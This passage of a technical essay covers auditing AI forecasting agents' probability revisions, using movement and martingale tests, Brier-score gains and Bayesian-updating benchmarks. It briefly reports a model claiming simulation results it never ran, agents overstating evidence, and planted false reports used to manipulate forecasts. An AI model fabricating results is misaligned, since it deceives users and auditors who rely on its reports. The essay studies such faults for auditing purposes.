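The forecast moved by 0.085 and ended slightly less certain than it began. Most of the excess comes from the newspaper's retraction, which wasn't the agent's fault, though the result looks like that of an agent that keeps changing its mind and learns nothing. If the agent had returned to exactly 0.55 after the retraction, the excess would still have been 0.075. A rational forecaster will have some questions where the news reverses and others where it all points the same way, and the excess cancels out only across many questions.

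A single series of forecasts can be evidence of irrational revision only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove a bound which implies that a rational forecast starting at 0.40 has at most a 5 per cent chance of total movement above 2.64 by the time the question resolves. The budget forecast's total movement will be 0.335 whichever way the vote goes. There is no equivalent limit for too little movement, because a rational forecast can rise in tiny steps while a feared event fails to happen.

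### What the movement test finds, and how much data it needs

With many series, the auditor averages the excess movement over all revisions and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty is easier to interpret, since 1 is the rational value and 1.20 means 20 per cent too much movement.

Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.20 for human forecasters. Their data came from a 2011–2014 forecasting study in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The average excess was 0.0137 per revision. The excess also seemed to be a lasting trait of individual forecasters. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with the excess in the second half. The ratio was 0.93 for an algorithm that gives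 live odds on baseball games and 1.05 for prices on the betting exchange Betfair.

An auditor can also use the movement ratio to look for anchoring. Augenblick and Rabin model a forecaster who raises each likelihood ratio to a power $\beta$. A forecaster with $\beta=1$ follows Bayes' rule, and one with a lower $\beta$ underreacts. In the anchored budget revision in the first section, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.6 moved the forecast as if the ratio were 1.91, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.42. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the movement ratio was close to $\beta$. It was 0.73 when $\beta$ was 0.75, and 1.27 when $\beta$ was 1.25.

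Those are averages over many simulated series, but a real audit will have far fewer. When $\beta$ was 0.85, the test detected the fault in 25 per cent of simulated samples of 30 questions and in 63 per cent of samples of 100. The figures for mild overreaction, with $\beta$ at 1.2, were 23 and 62 per cent. A test of whether each change correlates with the one before did much worse, detecting either fault in 14 per cent of samples of 100. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the series. Reaching that would take about 36 forecasts like the unfinished budget one, or 13 typical forecasts that start at 0.40 and run until the outcome is known.

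The questions should also be about different events. If an agent holds forty forecasts on one election, a single surprise will move them all, and treating them as forty separate tests will exaggerate the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by grouping their data by event and by forecaster when they calculated the margin of error.

The movement test and the Martingale Score are closely related. If forecasts neither rise nor fall on average, the formulas give

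$$\text{average excess movement}=-2\times\text{slope}\times\text{variance of the prior forecasts}$$

so a positive slope goes with too little movement and a negative slope with too much. An auditor who runs both on the same revisions and gets the same answer has learned little more than from running one. It also means that whatever distorts one test will distort the other.

### When the starting forecasts were wrong

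Suppose an agent's first forecasts are too cautious, but it updates perfectly after that. It gives 0.6 to a group of events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and 0.4 to a group that happen 20 per cent of the time. One piece of news then arrives on each question. The news is favourable for three in four of the events that happen and unfavourable for three in four of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for favourable news and 1/3 for unfavourable news.

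For the events at 0.6, favourable news raises the forecast to 0.82 and unfavourable news lowers it to 0.33. The agent's own probabilities imply that favourable news will arrive 55 per cent of the time, which would keep the average new forecast at 0.60. But these events are more likely than the agent thinks, so favourable news arrives 65 per cent of the time and the average new forecast is 0.65. For the events at 0.4, the average drops to 0.35 in the same way. Because high forecasts rise on average and low ones fall, the slope is +0.48. The agent handled every piece of news correctly, yet this slope is thirteen times the average that He and colleagues found in forecasting.

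The martingale property holds under the agent's own probabilities, but an auditor can only observe how often events happen. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) connect the two in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. They call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each forecast matches the true frequency of the event given all the forecasts up to that point. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when it remains a martingale after the outcome is appended. So a failed test shows that something is wrong with the starting forecasts or the updating, but not which.

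Overconfident starting forecasts have the opposite effect. An agent that forecasts 0.8 when it should forecast 0.6 will tend to lower its forecast as evidence arrives, which produces a negative slope and too much movement. Language models don't necessarily err in only one direction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models hedged towards 0.50, and tests a standard correction that pushes every forecast away from 0.50 (0.60 becomes 0.67, for example). The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so hedging probably wasn't the main fault of those forecasts.

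An auditor can separate the two faults once enough questions have resolved to measure the calibration of the first forecasts. If events first forecast at 0.6 happened 80 per cent of the time, the auditor can replace the first forecast with 0.8, apply the likelihood ratios implied by the agent's later revisions, and test the new series. In the example, the slope drops to zero. This correction requires outcomes, which partly defeats the purpose of a test that doesn't need them.

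### When the forecasts contain noise

A language model can give different answers to the same question with the same evidence. Say an agent's first forecast comes out a few points too high by chance, and its next version is a fresh attempt that doesn't repeat the error. The error raised the first forecast and lowers the change that follows by the same amount. Over many questions this creates a negative slope, even if the agent handles evidence perfectly:

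$$\text{slope}=-\frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{total variance of the first forecasts}}$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the first forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise alone produces a slope of −0.0064/0.0625, or about −0.10. An agent with a real slope of +0.11 would then have a measured slope of roughly zero, and the auditor would miss its entrenchment.

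Noise also inflates movement, because each change contains the errors of two versions. This adds twice the noise variance to the average squared change, or 0.0128 in this example, which is almost as large as the 0.0137 that Augenblick and Rabin found in people. They rejected noise as an explanation for their result because it would have required random errors with a standard deviation of 0.13 around a forecast of 0.50. Errors that large seemed implausible for people recording their own opinions, but they are less obviously implausible for a model whose answers vary from run to run.

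The inflation grows with the number of versions. If an agent made a fresh, noisy forecast every day for 88 days, the length of the FutureSim replay, noise would add about 1.1 to its movement, while the expected contribution from news is at most 0.25. The auditor can reduce the inflation by using only every seventh version, since the martingale property holds for any selection of dates fixed in advance. Noise would then add 0.15 over about twelve weekly changes. The operator can also reduce it by averaging several runs for each version. Averaging five independent runs shrinks the slope due to noise from −0.10 to about −0.02.

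Whether to remove the noise depends on what the auditor wants to know. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if someone's genuine beliefs fluctuate at random, the fluctuation is a departure from rational updating. A client who acts on the published number would probably agree, because a random eight-point error does as much harm as any other error of that size. But an auditor who wants to know whether the agent gives news the right weight needs to remove the noise first.

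Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out how to do this for both tests. Their correction to the slope uses three successive versions:

$$\tilde M=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_{t+1}-p_t,\;p_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(p_t,\;p_{t-1})}$$

It relates the latest change to the version before both of the ones being compared. If the errors are independent, the error in that older version has nothing in common with the errors in the change, so the false correlation disappears. For movement, they exploit the fact that two consecutive changes share one error with opposite signs. A version that is too high by chance makes the change before it larger and the change after it smaller. The size of this zigzag gives an estimate of the noise, which they subtract. (The reversals on Metaculus might have a similar cause, though a crowd's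 median should be less noisy than one model.)

The corrections were tested on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with noise added to its stated beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would have wrongly suggested that the agent overreacted. The corrections changed the slope to +0.002 and average excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

They then applied both tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Over ten rounds, the models chose which chemical recipes, molecules or protein variants to test next, and the software looked up each result in a table of existing data. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe. All five models still overreacted after the correction, with negative slopes and beliefs that moved too much. Their beliefs moved about three times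 as far in the first round as in later ones.

This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, but both studies may be right, because one tested models reasoning with no new data and the other gave them new data every round. An agent could become more confident in its opinion as it reasons and still overreact to new data. Neither study had models follow the news on a question for weeks, so neither gives an auditor a normal value for a forecasting agent.

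Overconfidence weakens the finding of overreaction, because it lowers the slope by itself and the noise correction doesn't remove this effect. Akke and colleagues report that the beliefs in their data were clearly overconfident, and they couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this.

The corrections also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a forecast that is kept up to date. If the agent can read its last version and stays close to it, Monday's error will still be present on Thursday. The movement correction also treats every back-and-forth change as noise. If an agent overreacts to each headline and reverses the change the next day, the correction would subtract some of that real overreaction.

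### Faults that pass both tests

An agent that never changes its forecasts has no movement, no fall in uncertainty and a slope of zero, so it passes both tests until the outcomes arrive. If its first forecasts were calibrated, it passes even then, because the final jumps to 0 or 1 balance the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin point out more generally that someone who misses or ignores a signal produces the same sequence as a rational person who never received it. Wilkinson and Ferro's definition of calibration also allows a forecaster to use only part of the available information, provided that later forecasts keep the information that earlier ones used. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a study that trains models to have more stable beliefs, treats the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for good probabilities. To detect that an agent that ignores the news forecasts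 worse than a better-informed one, an auditor has to score their accuracy.

The movement test also can't detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 0.50. The factor $(2p-1)$ is then zero, so the excess is zero wherever the forecast goes next. An agent that moved from 0.50 to 0.75 on every question, whatever the news, would pass. Either the intercept of the Martingale Score or the average change would reveal this.

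Opposite faults can also cancel out. In the Betfair data, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices overreacted early in an event and underreacted late, while the overall total was nearly balanced. An agent might similarly overreact to headlines and ignore official statistics. An auditor who has the dates can split the revisions by how much time was left, but needs the log to split them by type of news.

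Manipulation can also be very hard to detect. Suppose somebody plants a false report of a budget deal, the agent moves from 0.55 to 0.70, and nobody exposes the report before the vote. If the true chance is still 0.55, the expected excess movement by the end is 0.045. A large enough sample would probably reveal an attacker who did this on every question, but doing it on five questions out of three hundred would raise the average excess movement per question by less than 0.001.

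## Scoring revisions after the event is decided

Once parliament has voted, an auditor can compare every version of the budget forecast with the result. Scoring only the last version, or averaging the scores of all of them, doesn't separate the revisions that helped from the ones that hurt. For that the auditor needs the gain from each revision, which is the old probability's Brier score minus the new one's. With $p$ as the old probability, $q$ as the new one, and $Y$ as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

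$$G=(p-Y)^2-(q-Y)^2=(q-p)(2Y-p-q)$$

A positive gain means the revision brought the forecast closer to the outcome. The gains on one question add up to the total improvement from the first version to the last.

Take a forecast that moves from 0.40 to 0.60. If the event happens, the score falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. If it doesn't, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.36, a gain of −0.20. Suppose the new probability is calibrated, so that 60 per cent of such events happen. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point move. The same holds for any calibrated revision, because replacing $Y$ with its expected value $q$ gives

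$$E[G]=(q-p)(2q-p-q)=(q-p)^2$$

In the strict sense of "calibrated" needed here, 60 per cent of the events whose forecasts moved from 0.40 to 0.60 must happen. Getting 60 per cent across all events forecast at 0.60 isn't enough, because those that started at 0.40 might be less likely to happen than the rest.

### Moves that are too small or too large

Now suppose the evidence pointed to a probability $r$, and the agent moved only a fraction $k$ of the way there, so that $q=p+k(r-p)$. The expected gain is

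$$E[G]=(r-p)^2-(r-q)^2=k(2-k)(r-p)^2$$

The squared move is $k^2(r-p)^2$, so the ratio of expected gain to squared move is $(2-k)/k$.

| Fraction of the right distance moved ($k$) | Share of the available gain obtained | Ratio of gain to squared move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 |

A high ratio isn't a good result, because an agent with a ratio of 3 is moving half as far as it should and missing a quarter of the available gain. Anchoring is easy to overlook in accuracy scores because, as the middle column shows, an agent that stops 20 per cent short every time loses only 4 per cent of that gain.

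In the anchored budget revision from the first section, the agent moved from 0.55 to 0.70 when the evidence pointed to 0.85. Its expected gain is 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.0675, so the ratio of expected gain to the squared move is 3. If the agent drifts from 0.55 to 0.70 with no new evidence, the expected gain is −0.0225 and the ratio is −1. The ratio is also −1 if an invented report moves the forecast by the same amount, so the auditor still needs the log to tell drift from manipulation.

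To estimate the ratio, an auditor adds up the gains over many revisions and divides by the sum of the squared moves. Opposite faults can also cancel out in this ratio. If half of an agent's revisions are anchored and the other half are drift of the same size, the ratio is 1, as it would be for a perfect agent. Splitting the revisions by something known when the agent made them, such as whether the log lists new evidence, helps separate these faults. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sorts people's beliefs by the time left until the answer arrives, which it uses as a proxy for the strength of the news.

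Unlike the movement test, the ratio detects the agent that moves from 0.50 to 0.75 on every question. If only half of the events happen, that agent's ratio is −1. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never revises.

### Why one outcome settles little

Here are the gains for the budget forecast under both possible results:

| Revision | Gain if the budget passes | Gain if it fails | Expected gain if the new probability is right |
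|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.55, after the committee's approval | 0.1575 | −0.1425 | 0.0225 |
| 0.55 to 0.55, no news | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.70, after the newspaper's report | 0.1125 | −0.1875 | 0.0225 |
| 0.70 to 0.50, after the retraction | −0.1600 | 0.2400 | 0.0400 |

If the budget passes, the agent's response to the retraction looks like its worst revision, and it gets credit for believing a report that the newspaper later withdrew. If the budget fails, both verdicts reverse. The same thing happens on any single question, because after a "yes" every upward revision has a positive gain and every downward revision a negative one, whatever the agent's reasons were.

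Averaging removes this luck only slowly. For calibrated moves from 0.40 to 0.60, the average gain is 0.04, but each individual gain is either 0.20 or −0.20. An auditor would need about 96 such revisions, each on a different question, for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero. For five-point moves near 0.50, the auditor would need about 1,600. Each small revision therefore provides very little evidence, so when an agent revises in small steps, it makes sense to score its moves over a week or a month instead.

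### A bad first forecast leaves more to gain

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) discusses how to compare a model that forecasts 70 per cent and later 30 per cent with one that forecasts 30 per cent all along. If the event doesn't happen, the revision from 0.70 to 0.30 has a gain of 0.40. The steady model has no gain, although its forecasts were at least as good at every moment. The outcome can't show whether the steady model's early forecast was better founded or just lucky, with the other model reacting properly to news.

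Ranking agents by their gains favours those that start badly, because a model that already puts a high probability on the right answer has little room to improve. Jenkins and Cardei (2026) studied this problem in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, using seven models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models forecast 40 settled questions from the prediction site Manifold, first with no background and then with three increasingly full briefings. Jenkins and Cardei therefore recommend controlling for the starting score. When they did, the estimated link between progress by the third of the four stages and final accuracy became about three times as strong.

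Jenkins and Cardei also found signs that evidence reconstructed to test an agent can be skewed if whoever assembles it knows the outcome. When the language model writing the briefings knew the outcome but was told not to reveal it, the average probability on the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69 over the four stages. When the model didn't know, the probability rose only from 0.52 to 0.57. An audit of the first set of briefings had found explicit leaks in just 1.67 per cent of cases, so the model had probably selected evidence that favoured the correct answer without stating it. Jenkins and Cardei can't rule out that the uninformed model simply wrote weaker briefings. Either way, the person or model assembling the evidence shouldn't know the outcome.

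The choice of questions matters even more than the starting point. In the same experiment, differences between questions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in final Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5 per cent. Two agents' gains are hardly comparable unless both answered the same questions.

### Frequent, small updates in human forecasters

The best evidence on how revising relates to accuracy comes from human forecasters. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, using data on 481 questions and 515 forecasters who worked alone. Forecasters could update whenever they liked. On average, they made two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved by 20 percentage points when they updated. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the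 questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a question couldn't affect both.

People who updated often and in small steps did best. The study's Brier scale runs from 0 to 2, so the scores here are halved to match those used so far. People who made small, frequent updates scored 0.146, compared with 0.187 for large, frequent updates, 0.197 for small, infrequent updates and 0.216 for large, infrequent updates. Re-entering the same number, which made up 19 per cent of the average person's forecasts, was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

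The two habits seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were not more accurate at first, but their last forecasts were much better. That fits the idea that frequent updating improves accuracy but doesn't prove it, because frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Their last forecasts probably also came later, when the questions were easier.

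In a randomised experiment within the study, about half of the participants took an hour of forecasting training. Their updates were 12 per cent smaller (p = 0.012) and 15 per cent more frequent (p = 0.075) than those of untrained participants. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29 per cent of the training's effect on accuracy and more frequent updates for 17 per cent, though the interval for frequency includes zero. But the experiment randomised only the training. If the training made people better at judging evidence, that could have changed both their accuracy and their updating habits, without the habits affecting accuracy.

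The researchers warn against telling forecasters to make small updates. They recalculated everyone's last forecasts with each update made smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by up to 30 per cent worsened the scores by up to 4 per cent. Enlarging them by 20 to 30 per cent improved the scores by 0.3 per cent, which suggests that people, on the whole, updated slightly too little.

Yet the movement test gave the opposite result for the same people, particularly those who made large updates. Their forecasts moved too much, by an average of 0.074 per question. Bad first forecasts could explain both results. Say a forecaster starts at 0.80 when the evidence supports 0.50, and later moves to 0.60. This counts as excess movement under the movement test because the forecast has moved towards 0.50. But the update was too small, since it covered only two-thirds of the distance to 0.50. An auditor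 who uses both tests should expect some conflicting results of this kind.

Update frequency is an even weaker sign of skill for an AI agent than for a person. A person who returns to a question five times has usually chosen to pay attention to it, whereas an operator can make an agent revise every morning by changing a setting. Even among human superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant.

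### Do AI agents' revisions improve their scores?

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* compares the scores of its agent's first and last belief states in a research session, on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket-Sim, a set of Polymarket questions due to be settled the next day. It does this for two trained versions of the agent, DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO, which are named after reinforcement learning methods and built on a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters.

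| Agent | Questions | First Brier score | Last Brier score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepForecaster-PPO | ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | Polymarket-Sim | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 | −0.007 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | Polymarket-Sim | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.034 |

As the GRPO version did more research, its forecasts on ForecastBench became more confident but slightly worse. The average probability it gave to the likelier answer rose from 69.8 to 74.9 per cent.

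A few questions can dominate averages like these. One was whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. The PPO version started at 0.98 because it had found a high of $189.33. It then noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted, saw a market price that favoured "no", and lowered its forecast to 0.45. The answer was no, so the revision gained 0.76. An average gain of 0.030 over 126 questions adds up to 3.8, so if this question was among the 126, it supplied a fifth of the improvement. The GRPO version went from 0.04 to 0.95 on whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". It had learned that a central character was half-leprechaun, but it had also found a high price on Polymarket and used it, so it is unclear how much of the 0.92 gain came from the agent's own research.

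All of these revisions took place within a single session. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 230 settled Polymarket events at a series of past dates, which is closer to keeping a forecast up to date. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, searched news published up to each date. Many of the questions have several possible answers, so the Brier scores are higher than those above and can't be compared with them. The average score improved from 0.670 over the first third of an event's dates to 0.606 over the final third. Nearly all of the improvement came when there was news. The average gain per step was 0.071 in the quarter of steps with the most new evidence and 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

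An auditor would hope to see this pattern, but these agents had no memory of their earlier forecasts. When Ye and colleagues gave the agents a notebook with their previous assessment, the average score improved by about the same amount, from 0.671 to 0.612. An agent can therefore improve over time without revising anything, by starting again with more news. To find out whether an agent revises well, the auditor has to compare its revised forecasts with ones made from scratch on the same dates. Market prices improved far more over the same events, from 0.597 to 0.438, though traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive.

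### Late outcomes and hidden errors

The questions in the human tournament stayed open for a median of 81 days, and some ForecastBench questions run for ten years, so a client may act on a bad revision long before anyone can score it. Polymarket-Sim gets results within two or three days, but only by using questions that leave almost no time for news to arrive.

The earliest results are also a biased sample. A question about whether something will happen by December can be settled as "yes" in March, but usually not as "no". An auditor who scores only the questions settled by March will therefore see too many events that happened, and upward revisions will look better than they are. It's safer to wait until a deadline has passed and then score every question with that deadline.

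An auditor who can't wait for the outcome could score revisions against a later market price instead. If that price is calibrated and reflects everything the agent knew, the expected gain is the same as with the outcome, and the measured gain is less noisy. The price is a poor substitute if somebody has manipulated it, because an agent that followed the manipulation would appear to have improved its forecast.

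Scoring forecasts against outcomes may not expose bad reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports a check of 150 runs by leading agents on 30 live Polymarket questions, with errors verified by hand. Agents overstated evidence, reasoned illogically, and changed probabilities without enough support. But runs with errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal such errors, and they train their own agent with a rubric that grades the process instead.

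Thirty questions are too few to support that conclusion, because a moderate difference in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it records only whether the agent favoured the right side. An agent that drifts from 0.55 to 0.70 predicts "yes" before and after, so its accuracy stays the same while its expected Brier score gets worse. Brier scores on several hundred questions might reveal the harm. Average accuracy can hide other faults too. In an experiment described later, it stayed the same even when agents read fabricated news.

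## Benchmarks that compare updates with a reference answer

Outcomes arrive late, and one outcome is weak evidence about the quality of any one revision. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a test in which they know where the forecast should move after each piece of evidence. This reference answer lets them tell whether a single update is too large or too small, which the Martingale Score can't do. In a game with known rules, the reference comes from Bayes' rule. Other benchmarks take it from the model's own probabilities, from human forecasters or from the rules of logic. The benchmark based on human forecasters measures updating on real forecasting questions, while the rest use artificial tasks.

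### Coins and film ratings

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed language models 100 flips of a coin, one flip per message, and had them predict the next flip. The coin came up heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and the models didn't know which. If every bias was equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{next flip is heads})=\frac{1+\text{heads so far}}{2+\text{flips so far}}$$

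After eight heads in ten flips, the right answer is 9/12, or 0.75. The researchers read each model's forecast from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, so the models could not reason before answering. They tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families.

The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.50, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Accuracy also depended on how the evidence was divided into messages. The smallest Qwen model was off by an average of 26.4 percentage points when it received one flip per message, 15.3 points when it received ten, and 18.2 when all hundred came at once. The same effect could distort an audit that compares a revised forecast with a fresh one, because the revising agent received its news in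 pieces and the fresh run received it all at once. The gap was smaller in larger models, though, and the researchers found no such effect when each message contained a complete item of information, as a news article does.

A second task is closer to forecasting, because the model has to infer something hidden and then use it to predict something else. The models saw 50 film ratings by one user, with the titles disguised. They had to judge which of four types of user this was and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On a yes-or-no question it's simply the gap between the two forecasts. Here it runs from 0 (identical) to 100:

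| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for film rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models recognised the user better, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the right ones. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full spread of ratings, while the models received only averages. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "four stars" will be far from a reference that allows for three and five. Even so, overconfidence of this kind would matter in a forecast. An agent could judge correctly that the government has the votes for its budget and still give a poor probability that the budget passes by 30 June.

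### Evidence that fades

Bayes' rule gives an old piece of evidence the same weight as a new one of equal strength. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested whether language models do the same. They compared the models with a forecaster who weakens the existing belief slightly before taking in each new observation:

$$p'_{t-1}(\theta)\propto \big[p_{t-1}(\theta)\big]^{\gamma}$$

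Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$ the forecaster forgets nothing. For a yes-or-no forecast, the formula raises the odds to the power $\gamma$ at every step, which pulls the probability towards 0.50. With $\gamma=0.95$, ten updates on uninformative news would lower a budget forecast from 0.70 to 0.62. An auditor would see drift, although the cause is a steady loss of old evidence.

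Small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were given either 100 throws of a loaded die whose favoured face changed after the fiftieth throw, or 100 numbers whose average switched from 2 to −2 at the same point. The $\gamma$ that best matched each model's predictions was below 1 for every model. Models trained to follow instructions forgot faster than the versions without that training. The mismatch between a model and its best-fitting forgetful forecaster was typically under 13 per cent of the total error.

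Forgetting may have been reasonable here, because someone who suspects that a die might change should give old throws less weight. The die changed in every sequence, so the experiment can't show how much the models would forget if it stayed the same. For a forecast that is kept up to date, the right amount of forgetting depends on the evidence. An opinion poll from April is out of date by June, for example, while a record that a committee approved the budget in April is still accurate.

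### The effect of reasoning and code

Most of these models are old, and all of them had to answer without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) varied whether models could reason before answering in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Their ProteinWorld task describes eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that help distinguish them, with made-up names so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The model receives the starting probabilities and the exact statistical rules linking proteins to results. It picks an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for each class, repeating this until it has done six experiments.

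The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian answer $p$ and the model's answer $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The score is zero for a perfect match and very high when a model nearly rules out an outcome that is still possible. If the right forecast is 0.70, a forecast of 0.55 scores 0.05 and a forecast of 0.99 scores 0.78, although 0.99 is only about twice as far from 0.70.

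Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian who chose his own experiments. Three of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. In this mode, their divergence fell close to zero, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

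The researchers also built a harder version with no exact formula, where the answer has to come from simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it had no way to run code, it sometimes reported output from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. If an agent's stated reason includes "I simulated this", an auditor should therefore check the log for the run.

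These results change how to read the coin and film tests, because a model that fails to update correctly in a single step may update almost perfectly when it can write out the calculation. But ProteinWorld gives the model every likelihood. An agent forecasting from news reports has to estimate likelihoods itself, such as the probability that a party would promise its votes if the budget were going to fail.

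### The model's own probabilities as the reference

Where nobody knows the true likelihoods, researchers can ask whether the model's updates agree with the likelihoods it assigns itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, call their measure of this the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author. The researchers measured how probable a model found "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to a sentence about the favourite author, before and after the speaker mentions preferring "social observers". In separate runs they named the author first and measured how probable the model found the remark. That gives two numbers for each pair of authors $c_1$ and $c_2$ and each remark $x$:

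$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The coefficient is the correlation between the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the actual change in the log odds, calculated over 6,460 combinations from ten subjects. The two quantities would be equal if the updates followed Bayes' rule.

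Larger models were more coherent. The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, it correlated with the logarithm of model size at r = 0.906.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the moves, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore report the slope as well. It was well below the ideal value of 1 for every model, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across the model sizes they tabulate. With a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.6 would have the effect of evidence with a ratio of 2.1, and would move a budget forecast from 0.55 to 0.72 instead of 0.85. The researchers don't know why the slopes are so low, but suspect it has to do with the remarks being much less probable as text than the names were. They tested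 only models without instruction training, so the slopes are weak evidence about current agents.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the same coefficient to long games played by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses between two moves against an opponent of one of two types, each with its own habits. Each of the opponent's moves is evidence about its type, and the researchers computed the expected update from the known habits instead of the model's own likelihoods. They measured the model's belief by asking for it and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to read it from the model's internal activity.

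Coherence declined as the games went on. For the beliefs read from internal activity, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game and by the third turn of a poker game and a word game. Llama's updates began at about the right size and then became too small. Testing an agent on one update may therefore not show how well it will update over three months. However, the models had to name their moves without reasoning, and Filbry and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in Twenty Questions. Measurement error could also explain part of the decline, since a good forecaster may be nearly certain after many rounds, and log odds are hard to measure accurately when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

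Any test that combines answers from separate runs has another difficulty, because a mismatch between an update and separately elicited likelihoods may show only that the model answers differently in different conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities on groups of related events drawn from ForecastBench questions and looked for "Dutch books", sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who buys a ticket worth $1 if a budget passes for 60 cents, and one worth $1 if it fails for 50 cents, spends $1.10 to get $1 back. When the models answered in separate conversations, more than half the scenarios allowed such bets for nearly every model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Access to the earlier answers seems to have been enough to keep the later ones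 consistent.

### Human forecasters as the reference

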